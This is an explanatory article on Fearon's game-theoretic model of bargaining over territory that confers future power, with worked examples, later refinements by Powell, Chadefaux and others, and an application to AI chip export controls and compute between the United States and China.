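# Fearon's model of bargaining over sources of future power, applied to compute and AI

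## Fearon's 1996 model of conceding a source of power

In bargaining over sources of future power, a problem in the theory of conflict, two parties divide something valuable, and the share each party takes also strengthens it in the next negotiation. Territory is the standard example. Land can supply an army or control a border, so a state that gives it away faces a stronger rival later. The chips and data centres behind advanced AI may be a newer example. The question is whether the weaker party would ever give up such a thing without a fight and, if so, where the concessions would stop.

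### The puzzle of costly war

Both sides lose something by fighting a war, so there ought to be some settlement beforehand that leaves both better off than war would. The political scientist James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, illustrated this with two players who have $100 to divide. Either can refuse to settle and go to war, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole $100. War is therefore worth $30 to each player (half of $100, less $20). This is the player's outside option, meaning what it gets if it refuses the deal, and neither player should settle for less. Both do better than that with $50 each, or with any split from $31 and $69 to $69 and $31. The same holds for states, provided that they do not enjoy gambling for its own sake and can divide the thing in dispute finely enough.

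Fearon found two explanations convincing for why rational governments fight. The first is that governments have private knowledge of their own strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it, so neither side can be sure which settlements the other would accept. The second is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because one side cannot trust the other to keep it once the other is stronger. This can happen even when the two governments understand each other perfectly, because no court or police force can hold the stronger one to its word.

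Stalin's demand on Finland in 1939 is an example. He wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it feared he would use the islands as leverage for further demands, and the Winter War followed. Fearon claimed only that Stalin's inability to bind himself "may have led or contributed" to that war. He added in a footnote that he was formalising the argument and finding the conditions for war to be restrictive.

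Fearon (1996) formalized this problem in a conference draft, *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, which deals mainly with states and territory. He thought the same problem could arise between firms bargaining over market shares under the threat of a price war, or between political parties negotiating an electoral law they will then compete under.

Fearon observed in his conclusion that, without a model, one can make a plausible case for several contradictory outcomes. One is war, because the side that gains cannot promise not to demand more later. Another is a frozen status quo, because each side sees where a concession would lead and refuses to make one. A third is that such bargaining is most stable under offense dominance, which in this model means that a small change in resources near equality greatly changes the odds of victory. A small concession then matters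 more, so a threat to refuse it is easier to believe.

### The game

Two states divide a territory of size 1, and x is state 1's share. In every period, state 1 proposes a new take-it-or-leave-it division, which state 2 can accept or fight. If state 2 accepts, both states enjoy their shares for that period and the game continues to the next. A war eliminates one state and gives the winner the whole territory from then on. War reduces state 1's payoff by c₁ and state 2's by c₂, whoever wins.

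State 1's chance of winning a war is given by the power function p(x), where x is the share it held in the previous period. Fearon pictured each demand as a land grab that presents state 2 with a fait accompli. If state 2 fights back at once, state 1 has had no time to turn its gains into military strength, so the old odds apply. If state 2 lets the grab stand, state 1 enters the next period stronger. Power in this model therefore shifts because of the concessions themselves, as Powell (2006) later stressed in *War as a Commitment Problem*, and not because one economy outgrows the other.

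The last parameter is the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period relative to this one. If holding the whole territory for one period is worth 1, holding it forever is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 10 when δ is 0.9. A period includes both the time it takes to answer an offer and the time a state needs to exploit its new resources. Both states know all of these quantities, so neither can bluff about them.

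State 1 wants the largest demand that state 2 will accept. Write x for the division the states inherit from the last period and y for the new demand. If state 2 values territory in proportion to its size, the largest acceptable y solves this equation:

(1 − p(x)) / (1 − δ) − c₂ = (1 − y) + δ × [ (1 − p(y)) / (1 − δ) − c₂ ]

The left side is the value to state 2 of fighting now, which is its chance of winning at the old odds times the value of holding everything forever, minus the cost of the war. The right side is the value of conceding. State 2 keeps 1 − y in peace for one period and then faces the next period at the new, usually worse, odds. The term in square brackets is what a war would be worth to it at that point. State 2 gets exactly this much from then on, because it can always fight next period, and state 1, which makes the offers, will again offer only enough to leave it indifferent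 between accepting and fighting.

Such a demand always exists. As y rises, the right-hand side falls, because state 2 keeps less land now and has worse odds later. At y = 0 the right-hand side is larger than the left, and at y = 1 it is smaller (unless state 2 is already so weak that it would surrender everything without a fight). If p(x) is continuous, the right-hand side falls without jumps, so it equals the left at exactly one point. The demand at that point may be only slightly more than state 1 already has, or even less, in which case state 1 makes the concession.

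State 1 prefers making this demand to provoking a war. War wastes c₁ and c₂, and since state 2 gets exactly what a war would have given it, state 1 gets everything the two states save by avoiding war. Fearon proved that the game has exactly one subgame perfect equilibrium (a pair of strategies from which neither state would gain by deviating at any stage) and that no war occurs in it. The proof assumes that neither state likes risk, that the states can divide the territory as finely as they like, and that p(x) is continuous; war can occur if one of these assumptions fails.

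So the inability to make binding promises is not enough to cause a war, even when the thing conceded is a source of power. *Bargaining and War* (Baliga and Sjöström 2013), a survey of formal models, reaches the same conclusion with a version of Fearon's game. In the peaceful outcome, one side may transfer only a very small amount today, and both expect more transfers later, sized so that both sides prefer peace at every step.

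### Why state 2 resists large concessions and yields small ones

The simplest power function is p(x) = x, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the territory. Let δ be 0.9 and let state 2's cost of war, c₂, be 1, which is the value of holding the whole territory for one period. The states start with equal shares.

Fighting immediately is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to state 2. Suppose state 1 demands 0.51. If state 2 accepts, it gets 0.49 this period and a position next period worth 0.49 × 10 − 1 = 3.9, or 3.51 after discounting. The total is 4, the same as from fighting, so state 2 accepts. If state 1 demanded 0.6, accepting would give state 2 only 0.4 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.1, so it would fight.

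With this power function the equation reduces to y = x + c₂(1 − δ)². State 1 gains 0.01 in every period, and by Fearon's formula state 2 disappears after 50 periods. (The end could come a little sooner. Once state 1 holds 0.9, a war is worth exactly nothing to state 2, which then has no reason to refuse a demand for all the rest.)

Suppose instead that territory has no effect on power, so the odds stay at one half whatever the states agree. Fearon's formula, applied to the starting share x, then gives a demand of x + c₂(1 − δ). State 1's share rises by 0.10 at once to 0.6 and stays there forever. When territory does affect power, state 1 takes ten periods to reach 0.6, but its share keeps growing after that.

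The difference comes from how much state 2 loses by conceding territory. A concession delays war by one period. Since a loss of 1 next period counts as only 0.9 today, the delay is worth 0.1 to state 2, which will accept a loss of up to 0.1 in return. If the odds of winning a war are fixed, conceding 0.1 of the territory loses state 2 exactly 0.1, because it is just as strong next period. If territory brings power, each concession also lowers what state 2 could expect from a war in every later period. With these numbers, the total loss is ten times as large, so state 2 will concede only a tenth as much.

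The guess about a frozen status quo was partly right: because a concession affects future power, state 2 resists more strongly and will fight over a demand it would otherwise have accepted. But it still gives in to small demands, because it cannot credibly threaten a war "over a small enough piece of salami", as Fearon put it, borrowing the image of salami tactics from the strategist Thomas Schelling. State 2 therefore concedes gradually, through a series of transfers each too small to be worth a war.

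State 2 foresees the whole path from the first period and makes no mistake in accepting it, because the shrinking stream of peaceful shares is worth about 4 to it at the outset, the same as a war. More patience would slow state 2's elimination but not prevent it. With δ at 0.99, each slice shrinks to 0.0001 and the process takes 5,000 periods. A higher cost of war speeds up the process, because state 2 will then give up more to put war off.

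### Offense dominance and defense dominance

Proportional odds are a special case, and Fearon warned against giving it a privileged place. He compared it with a family of straight-line power functions,

p(x) = ½(1 − b) + bx,

with the result held between 0 and 1. Equal shares always give equal odds, and the slope b measures how sharply the odds respond to a change in resources. A slope below 1 is defense dominance: a small state keeps a reasonable chance against a large one. A slope above 1 is offense dominance. Scholars of international relations use both terms loosely, often to include the advantage of striking first, which Fearon's slope leaves out.

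Among the divisions at which either side could still win a war, there is at most one where state 2 is exactly indifferent between fighting and keeping its share forever, and where state 1 would therefore repeat the same demand. It lies at

x* = ½ + c₂(1 − δ) / (1 − b).

With b = 0.5 and the same δ and c₂ as before, the formula gives 0.7. At that division state 2 has a 40 per cent chance of winning, so a war is worth 4 − 1 = 3 to it, the same as holding 0.3 of the territory forever. From an equal split, state 1 gains about 0.018 in the first period and a little less in each period after that, so its share rises slowly towards 0.7.

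Now suppose state 1 starts with 0.9 of the land. State 2 has only a tenth but would still win a war 30 per cent of the time. Fighting is worth 2 to state 2 and keeping its tenth forever is worth 1, so it would rather fight now than live with the present division forever. Fearon called such a state dissatisfied. To avoid war, state 1 has to hand back some territory each period, until the division nears 0.7. The division approaches the same point from any start strictly between 0 and 1. State 1 gets more than half only because it makes all the offers, and this advantage shrinks as the states become more patient. At δ = 0.99, the division would settle at 0.52.

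With b = 2 the formula gives 0.4, but this balance is unstable, so any departure from it grows. If the states start with an equal split, state 1 has more than 0.4, and its first gain is only about 0.005. But that gain improves its odds by twice as much, and each later gain is larger than the one before. State 2 is eliminated in roughly half the time it lasted under proportional odds.

If state 1 instead starts with a share of 0.3, the process runs the other way. State 2 would now win a war nine times in ten and prefers fighting to the status quo, so state 1 must make a concession, even though it is the one making the offers. The concession weakens it and forces a larger one in the next period. State 1's share falls towards 0.1 and stops there, because state 2 would then be certain to win a war, but the land it would gain is worth no more than the cost of fighting. As the states become more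 patient, this remaining share shrinks towards zero.

The two cases differ in how fast a state loses military strength relative to territory. Under defense dominance, a state that gives up territory keeps most of its military strength. Soon it is strong for its size, has less to lose by fighting, and refuses to concede more. Under offense dominance, the state loses strength faster than territory, so each concession leaves it in the same predicament but weaker.

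Offense dominance therefore makes the bargaining less steady, even though it shrinks the first slice that state 2 will yield from an equal split. That slice is about 0.005 when b is 2, compared with 0.01 when b is 1 and about 0.018 when b is 0.5. But state 2 still yields it, and is then in a worse position to refuse the next one.

These straight lines are a simplification, with kinks or jumps near the ends of the range, but Fearon reported very similar results for smooth curves, a case he had to solve by computer. He also predicted from this pattern that, broadly, small states should disappear in periods when military technology favours the offense, and secessionists should do better when it favours the defense. He admitted that this prediction went somewhat beyond the model, which has only two players and so leaves out the coalitions that form in a world of many states.

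### Other ways of bargaining

All of these paths assume that only state 1 can make offers, a large advantage that could explain the results. Fearon therefore let the states use any bargaining procedure in each period, provided that either state can fight instead of accepting a division. He could no longer calculate the exact path, but he could show which direction it must take.

The argument depends on dissatisfied states, meaning those that would rather fight than live with the present division forever. If a dissatisfied state expects the division to keep moving against it, it should fight immediately, because its odds of winning will only get worse. So a peaceful path that moves in one direction can pass through a division that leaves a state dissatisfied only if the path is moving in that state's favour.

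For example, let c₁ also be 1. With b = 0.5, state 1 is dissatisfied whenever it holds less than 0.3, and state 2 is dissatisfied whenever state 1 holds more than 0.7. Whatever the procedure, peaceful bargaining that starts outside this range must lead into it. If state 1 makes every offer, the division ends up at the end of the range that suits it best. With b = 2, neither state is dissatisfied when state 1 holds between 0.4 and 0.6. Whether an equal split lasts depends on the procedure, but once the division leaves that range, it keeps shifting until the weaker state has lost everything or nearly everything.

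This general result covers only monotonic sequences, meaning paths on which state 1's share never reverses direction. Without that restriction, the states could in theory alternate between two lopsided divisions. Fearon thought such paths implausible, and wasteful for states that dislike risk. He expected similar results for any path that moves in small enough steps.

The theorem also requires that each state be dissatisfied at some division. Proportional odds, p(x) = x, fail this condition because neither state ever prefers a war to the division it has. The outcome then depends almost entirely on the bargaining procedure. State 2 loses its territory over 50 periods because state 1 makes the offers. If state 2 made them instead, it could gradually take state 1's territory the same way.

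## When the bargaining breaks down, and how later models changed the answer

Fearon's no-war result rests on three assumptions, about risk, divisibility and continuity. He spent little time on the first and thought the other two more likely to fail. A government that enjoys gambling might prefer war to a safe settlement of equal average value, but it would hardly consider that war a waste. Fearon also doubted that many leaders would gamble this way with the survival of their regime.

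### Indivisible territory

A government may gain nothing from part of a region if nationalists at home care only about the whole. Parties negotiating an electoral law may have only a few workable systems to choose from. In such cases, the smallest possible concession can be larger than the other side is willing to make.

Suppose the states can divide the territory only into tenths, and the odds of victory follow the defense-dominant line from earlier, with a slope of 0.5. Both states are patient, with δ at 0.99, so holding all the territory forever is worth 100. War reduces each state's payoff by 1. State 1 holds 0.4 of the territory and would win a war 45 per cent of the time. It is dissatisfied because war is worth 44 to it and the present division only 40. State 2 would rather fight than concede a tenth, because war is worth 54 to it and the half it would have left is worth at most 50.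 Both states would prefer a permanent division that gave state 1 between 0.44 and 0.46 to a war, but they can't divide the territory that finely.

Fearon found that sufficiently patient states will fight whenever one of them is dissatisfied, no matter how small the smallest slice is. Losing a slice lowers a state's odds in a war by a fixed amount in every later period, and a patient state cares more about those losses than about the short delay of war it gets in return.

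Powell denied that indivisibility is a separate cause of war. War over an indivisible object is a lottery in which both sides also suffer heavy losses from fighting, so both would gain by holding a lottery with the same odds and no fighting. In the example, the states could toss a coin to decide whether state 1 gets 0.4 or 0.5. The toss is worth 45 to state 1 and 55 to state 2, one more than war for each. But whichever state lost the toss would prefer war to accepting the result, since state 1 would be left with 0.4 or state 2 would have to hand over the tenth. Powell compared this to arbitration, which saves the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser cannot go to court anyway. He extended the argument to leaders who like risk, since they too would prefer a lottery without fighting to war. On his account, the states fight in all these cases because they cannot bind themselves to a deal that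 would be better for both.

### A jump in power

The other cause of war is a jump in power, where a tiny transfer of territory sharply changes the odds of victory. Suppose δ is 0.9 and war again costs each state 1. State 1 holds 0.4 of the territory and would win a war with probability 0.55. If it gains any more land, that probability jumps to 0.8.

War is worth 0.55 × 10 − 1 = 4.5 to state 1, while keeping its present share forever is worth 4. State 1 is dissatisfied, so state 2 must concede something or fight. Fighting is worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 to state 2. If it concedes a small amount, it keeps just under 0.6 for one period and then faces a rival that would win a war with probability 0.8. War would then be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to state 2, and since state 1 makes the offers, state 2 will get no more than that. Conceding is therefore worth about 0.6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5, which is less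 than 3.5, so state 2 fights.

Any permanent division that gave state 1 a share between 0.45 and 0.65 would be better for both states than this war. An equal split, for instance, would be worth 5 to each. State 1 would promise to stop there if state 2 could believe the promise. But once state 1 has the extra land, it has an incentive to use its new strength to demand more.

A jump causes war only if one of the states is dissatisfied. If state 1's chance of winning a war at a division of 0.4 were only 0.45, war would be worth 3.5 to it, less than the 4 it already has. State 2 would still refuse to concede anything, but state 1 would not fight, so the division would stay at 0.4.

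Fearon gave the example of two states whose border is a river, with a capital on each side. Each state can defend itself if it controls its whole bank, but faces rapid conquest if it loses any of it. If the two are equally strong, the border holds. If state 1 then becomes better at turning its resources into military power, it may prefer war to the old border. State 2 cannot satisfy state 1 by ceding a little land on its own bank, because that land would let state 1 take the rest.

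Mountain ranges and lines of fortifications could have the same effect, as could "strategic" territory such as the Golan Heights, where a small loss of land means a large loss of military advantage. Fearon also reported a suggestion by the political scientist Harrison Wagner that some jumps may exist only in leaders' minds. Leaders may believe that they have a chance with the land they now hold and would be crushed if they gave up any more, rather than think in finely graded probabilities.

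### Why moderate imbalances are dangerous

Indivisibility and jumps lead to war only when a state is dissatisfied, which happens when its odds of winning are well above its share of the territory. At an equal split, two equally efficient states have equal odds, so neither has this reason to fight. At the extremes, a tiny state has almost no chance of winning, and a state that owns nearly everything has too little left to gain to cover the cost of a war. The gap between odds and shares is widest when power is moderately out of balance.

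Which state presses for more land depends on military technology: the smaller one under defense dominance, the larger one under offense dominance.

This bears on diplomats' long-held view that imbalances of power cause wars. Critics such as the historian Geoffrey Blainey replied that the weak usually yield to the strong, and that an even match is more dangerous because both sides may overrate their chances. Fearon considered the critics' point a "paralyzing objection" when what is in dispute has no effect on future power, since the weaker side can then always offer enough to avoid a war. The diplomats' view can be right when a small concession would greatly weaken the side making it.

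### How large the jump must be

Powell looked for a single condition behind several kinds of war. In his account, war is certain if the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the surplus saved by peace:

δM₁(next) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)]

Here M₁ and M₂ are what each state can expect from fighting, and B is the value of holding everything forever. When the condition holds, state 2 fights because state 1, once stronger, will never accept less than its new war payoff, which leaves too little to persuade state 2 not to fight today.

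The condition is sufficient for war but not necessary. In the worked example, state 1's war payoff rises from 4.5 to 7, so the left side is 0.9 × 7 − 4.5 = 1.8. The states fight even though this is smaller than the surplus on the right, 10 − 4.5 − 3.5 = 2. This happens because the condition is calculated as if state 2 got the best possible terms, which are the whole territory this period and everything beyond state 1's war payoff afterwards. Those terms would be worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to state 2, slightly more than its war payoff of 3.5. In the actual game, state 2 keeps at most 0.6 this period and gets only its own war payoff afterwards.

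Powell also objected that jumps lead to war too easily in Fearon's model. If the states are patient enough and one of them is dissatisfied at the point of the jump, a jump of any size is enough to cause war. Rivers and ridges must make small jumps common, so this result would be important if it were robust. But it depends on how the model counts the cost of war. Each state bears a fixed cost once, while the value of the territory grows without limit as the states become more patient. With costs of 1 each, war uses up 20 per cent of the total value when δ is 0.9 and 2 per cent when δ is 0.99. For very patient states, war uses up almost none of the value, so there is almost no surplus to offset a loss of power.

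Powell assumed instead that war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, no matter how patient the states are. The jump must then be at least d/(1 − d) to make war certain, which is 0.25 when d is 0.2. Suppose state 1 holds 0.7 of the territory and has a 0.6 chance of winning a war. For very patient states only the long-run average matters, so war is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 per period to state 1 and 0.32 to state 2. State 2 is dissatisfied because it holds only 0.3, so state 1 must concede something. If the concession cuts state 1's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.5, state 2 will require 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 from then on. State 1 keeps 0.6, which is better than war. If its chance falls to 0.3, state 2 will require 0.56 and state 1 will keep only 0.44, so it fights. State 1 breaks even when its chance falls by 0.25.

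Powell set out a limit to the objection in an appendix. His threshold applies when the state that has to concede also makes the offers, because it then keeps everything saved by avoiding war. If the dissatisfied state makes the offers, it takes that saving, and any jump still leads to war between very patient states. Fearon had considered only this second case, so his result still holds there.

The same threshold appears when power shifts for outside reasons, such as faster economic growth. A patient declining state that makes the offers will attack first if its rival's odds of winning are about to rise by more than d/(1 − d). Powell applied the same reasoning to first-strike advantages. A state that chooses to talk gives its rival the chance to strike first, and so suddenly loses power. Fearon's wars over sources of power are therefore one case of a broader problem, in which large and rapid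 shifts in power undermine deals that both sides want.

Powell cited the late 1930s as evidence that uncertainty alone cannot explain war. Britain and France made growing concessions to Hitler while they were unsure of his aims. As Britain grew more certain of his aims, it became more willing to fight because it concluded that it did not want to give him what he wanted. The argument rests on a judgement about what would have happened if both sides had known everything, and Powell granted that Hitler's doubts about British resolve probably affected when the war began.

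### Trading weapons as well as land

A state whose rise frightens its neighbours could in principle agree to rise less. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) built a two-period model in which states bargain separately over territory, which they value for itself, and capabilities such as warships, which matter only for winning wars. War never occurs in the model's equilibrium, however large the coming shift in power would otherwise be. The rising state gives up capabilities in the first period, which leaves it too weak to exploit its rival in the second, so the rival doesn't have to rely on a promise of restraint.

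In the worked example, this would let state 1 take half the territory while scrapping enough weapons to lower its chance of winning a war from 0.8 back to 0.5. Each state would then get 5 from peace, compared with 4 from war.

Chadefaux's main historical case is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. After the First World War, the United States announced that it would build a navy "second to none", and its economy was strong enough for it to overtake the Royal Navy. The treaty limited the fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and involved destroying 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones. Fleets suit such a bargain because they take years to build.

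Chadefaux also discussed the European Coal and Steel Community, which France, West Germany and other states founded in 1951. It placed two industries essential to war under a common High Authority, which could monitor production and impose fines. The Authority could not physically enforce its decisions, but its monitoring would give early warning if a member began to arm. Germany could meanwhile keep growing, which made the arrangement easier to accept than the Versailles treaty. The Community also had commercial aims, as he acknowledged, so it is not a pure case of trading power for security.

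These cases show that states bargain over the means of war. They give weaker evidence that such bargains prevent wars, since nobody knows what would have happened without them. Chadefaux argued that states make more of these bargains than it appears, because they often hold back from arming to avoid alarming others, without signing anything. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, since even a peace without a treaty can count in its favour.

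### When trading power fails

The remedy works less well when benefits and capabilities are the same thing, as in Fearon's game. Chadefaux showed that war is then possible even if p(x) is continuous, provided the states differ in patience. The no-war result had assumed that both states had the same discount factor.

For example, suppose two states bargain over a territory for two periods. Holding all of it is worth 1 per period, and a war lowers each state's payoff by 0.05. State 1 holds 0.85 of the land and has a 0.6 chance of winning a war in the first period. Its chance of winning in the second period will be 0.4 if it keeps 0.75 of the land, and 0.3 if it keeps 0.65. State 1 makes the offers. It values both periods equally, so a war in the first period is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.05 = 1.15 to it.

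If state 2 also values both periods equally, the states can settle. State 2 accepts 0.25 now, which is less than it could expect from a war in this period alone, because it will be stronger next period and get 0.55. State 1 gets 0.75 now and 0.45 later, a total of 1.2.

If state 2 cares only about the present, it insists on at least 0.35 immediately, which is its chance of winning minus the cost of war. State 1 would keep 0.65 now, but with only a 0.3 chance of winning next period, it could expect just 0.35 then. Its total of 1 is less than the 1.15 it expects from war, so it fights. The danger arises when the declining state is patient and the rising state is impatient. Chadefaux suggested that this might describe a declining autocracy facing a rising democracy, but warned that nobody can observe discount factors directly.

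Third parties can make bargaining break down even when the states are equally patient. A state that disarms to reassure one neighbour also weakens itself against another, and it may lose more to the second than it would by fighting the first. Chadefaux derived this from a model with three states in which the outer two never interact and no state can form an alliance. He called these assumptions unrealistic, so the result shows only that the problem can arise.

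Domestic politics can also obstruct an agreement. When Japan's prime minister, Hamaguchi, signed a follow-up to the Washington treaty in 1930, many right-wing politicians and the army saw it as treason, and someone tried to assassinate him that year. If a government falls, its successor may not keep to the agreed reductions.

Finally, some capabilities come only in large units, which brings back the problem of jumps. Chadefaux gave the example of a state's first nuclear weapon. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) considered whether advanced AI could shift power as sharply, though they judged the probability of war low in absolute terms.

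### Whether rivals can see the shift coming

Giving up weapons reassures a rival only if the rival would notice if the weapons returned. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, made visibility central. They argued that most large and rapid shifts in power come from deliberate military investment and few from economic growth, so a state can choose whether to create such a shift. If its rival can see the investment, the threat of a preventive attack deters the state from investing, because the weapons would provoke a war before they were ready. In their model, peace prevails when investment is perfectly transparent, even if the potential shift is large.

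When a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to arm in secret and reveal the result once it is too late to stop. Its rival knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence that any programme exists. Debs and Monteiro thus changed the account of which shifts in power are dangerous. A large shift that everyone can observe may be safer than a smaller one that a state could hide.

But uncertainty does not always make war more likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* models states that must estimate future shifts in power from past and present capabilities. It finds that commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than models predict when they assume states know exactly what is coming. The two results concern different kinds of uncertainty, since a state that is unsure how fast its rival will grow may have less reason to attack than one that suspects its rival of hiding weapons.

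### Other revisions

Later theorists also found routes to war that need no shift in power. Powell described one in which a state can deter its rival forever but finds the expense too great. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried in a letter that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to dictatorship. Spaniel, Bils and Judd (2020) found in *Stall Wars* that if a war takes time, an impatient state may fight one it expects to lose, because it holds some of the prize while the fighting lasts. The Tamil Tigers, for example, ran a de facto state in Sri Lanka for more than two decades before their defeat. The *Stall Wars* model requires unequal patience, like Chadefaux's result, but the odds of victory never change. Spaniel and colleagues thought that bargaining over sources of power would, if anything, make peace more likely in their setting.

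The assumption that every war eliminates one side also matters. *Analyzing strategic behavior in a dynamic model of bargaining and war* (Doğan, Keskin and Sağlam, 2023) keeps Fearon's idea that land brings future power but lets each war decide only the land in dispute, so the loser can survive and bargain again. The model produces six types of outcome, depending on its parameter values.

Peace may also be inefficient. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) adds trade barriers to the standard model of a declining state facing a rising one. The barriers don't slow the shift in power, but they shrink the total wealth the two states have to divide, which may leave the declining state with less reason to attack.

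## Chips and compute as objects of bargaining between states and companies

Compute is the capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, to train and run AI models. It has much in common with the territory in Fearon's model, although applying the model to compute is an extension. A company can use the chips it buys to sell services immediately and to build stronger models. Chips are also easy to divide, because a government can license the sale of 10,000 as readily as 100,000.

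Chips can also add to military strength. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick 2026) draws on a study of thousands of Chinese military purchasing documents, which include requests for AI to fuse sensor data, coordinate drone swarms and advise commanders. The military could benefit from American chips by acquiring them through third-party distributors or by adopting a commercial model that a Chinese company trained on them. DeepSeek's models, for example, appear repeatedly in the documents. Bresnick granted that some uses, especially image recognition, don't need advanced chips.

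### Where compute differs from territory

If a chip seller refuses a sale, both sides keep what they have, unlike in a war. The seller can find another customer, and the buyer can make do with older, domestic or smuggled chips. In Fearon's game, state 2 gives up a slice of land to put off a war, whereas a chip seller sells because the buyer pays or because the buyer threatens to withhold something else. Only the second case looks much like Fearon's.

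The stock of compute also grows, while the territory in the model has a fixed size. Suppose a seller holds 80 units of compute and a buyer holds 20. If the seller hands over 5 of its existing units, as a state cedes land, the buyer ends up with 25 per cent of the total. If the seller instead sells 5 new units, the buyer has 25 of 105, or 23.8 per cent. If the seller makes 25 new units and keeps 20 of them, the buyer's share stays at 20 per cent. A seller that expands fast enough can therefore supply a rival without reducing its own share, which protects its position if power depends on shares. If power depends instead on having enough compute to train a particular kind of model, the buyer's 25 units matter regardless of how many the seller has.

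Chips become obsolete and land does not, so a seller of chips can take back much of a concession by halting sales and waiting, while a state that has ceded a province cannot. Suppose that a quarter of each side's chips become obsolete after the sale of 5 new units. If the seller replaces its own losses and refuses to sell any more, it still has 80 units, but the buyer has only 18.75, or 19 per cent of the total, which is less than it started with.

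This works only while the buyer can't make its own replacements. Bresnick reported that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make about 750,000 of its newest chips in 2026, which together would provide less than 1 per cent of the computing capacity its American competitors would produce. China's outside option is poor for now, though it is spending tens of billions of dollars to improve it.

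Chip factories resemble the territory in Fearon's model more closely than chips do, because they stay in one place and keep producing. The most important ones are in Taiwan, where TSMC makes Nvidia's chips, and a failure to agree over them could lead to war. Feng's honours thesis, *How does uncertainty over a critical asset ...* (2025), models Taiwan's chip industry as such an asset in a crisis between China, Taiwan and the United States. In the model, when all three are unsure how much the industry will matter, better prospects for it make a wider war more likely. But if the industry matters enough, China avoids actions that risk war because it expects the United States to step in.

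### How chip controls became a bargaining counter

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, restricted sales to China of high-performance chips and the equipment for making them. Officials presented this strictly as a security measure. According to *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, the United States had never treated export controls as something to bargain with. It adjusted them when a threat or a technology changed, and it expanded the chip controls in 2023 and 2024 for the same reasons.

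In 2025, the United States and China began to trade concessions on export controls. After President Trump raised tariffs in April, China restricted exports of several rare earths, metals that American carmakers and weapons manufacturers depend on, and in May it stopped rare-earth exports altogether. The United States responded with controls on chip-design software and on ethane, a raw material for plastics with no obvious security importance. In a June settlement, China agreed to license rare-earth exports again, and the United States agreed to lift its new controls and allow licensed sales of Nvidia's H20 chip. In the autumn, each side again announced sweeping new controls, then suspended its most far-reaching rules for a year.

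The June settlement resembles Fearon's game more than any other part of this history, because the United States gave up part of a strategic resource to avoid a painful alternative. It differs in that both sides were making threats, and the chips did not strengthen China's control of rare earths, which was the source of its leverage.

The next concessions were for money, and Bauerle Danzman (2026), in *A Strategy of Extraction*, described them as auctioning access. In August 2025 the administration let Nvidia and its competitor AMD sell to China in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, after first asking for 20. In December it approved sales of the H200, a more capable chip, for a 25 per cent cut, and in January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argued in *The LLM Mirage* that these concessions were easy to make because officials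 had never defined the military use of AI they wanted to prevent, and so had no fixed standard for judging a change in the permitted level of compute.

Few H200s reached China at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, a US official, described the number as a "very small quantity" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). By August Beijing was issuing import licences case by case. The first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, whose US allowances were thought to be up to 100,000 chips each, but most of those chips had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

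Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of these licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, but in November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it had stopped shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) also reported that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. The United States still has a policy of reviewing sales case by case, but no further shipments are currently planned.

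Beijing's refusal fits poorly with the comparison to land. No state in Fearon's model turns down territory, because more territory always makes it stronger. China has an acute shortage of AI chips, but it refused most of those it was offered in order to reduce its dependence on American technology.

On October 16, 2026, China also proposed export restrictions on 23 AI technologies. Chan (2026), in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, reported that the draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and could restrict any model with 2 trillion or more parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). A model would also qualify for restriction if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations or if it ranked in the world's top ten, according to Rong Zhihui (荣智慧, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*. Technology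 that is already public would be exempt, including the open versions of China's best-known models.

Rong traced the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese-built AI agent whose developer moved to Singapore in 2025 and agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. In April 2026 Beijing ordered the parties to undo the sale, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. The public consultation on the draft closed on November 15. Until the final rules are issued, exporters must register certain transfers in advance.

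### Rented compute

Chinese companies can use American chips without owning them. Bresnick noted that ByteDance and Alibaba have trained models on chips in other countries' data centres. Renting looks like a way to separate benefits from capabilities, as Chadefaux's states did by trading away warships. The customer uses the chips, but the owner keeps them and can end the service at any time.

How well renting out chips works as an alternative to selling them depends on what the tenant does with them. If the tenant only runs an existing model, it has nothing left when the rental ends. Renting for training is much closer to a sale, because the tenant keeps the model it trains, and a few months' rental may add to its strength for years.

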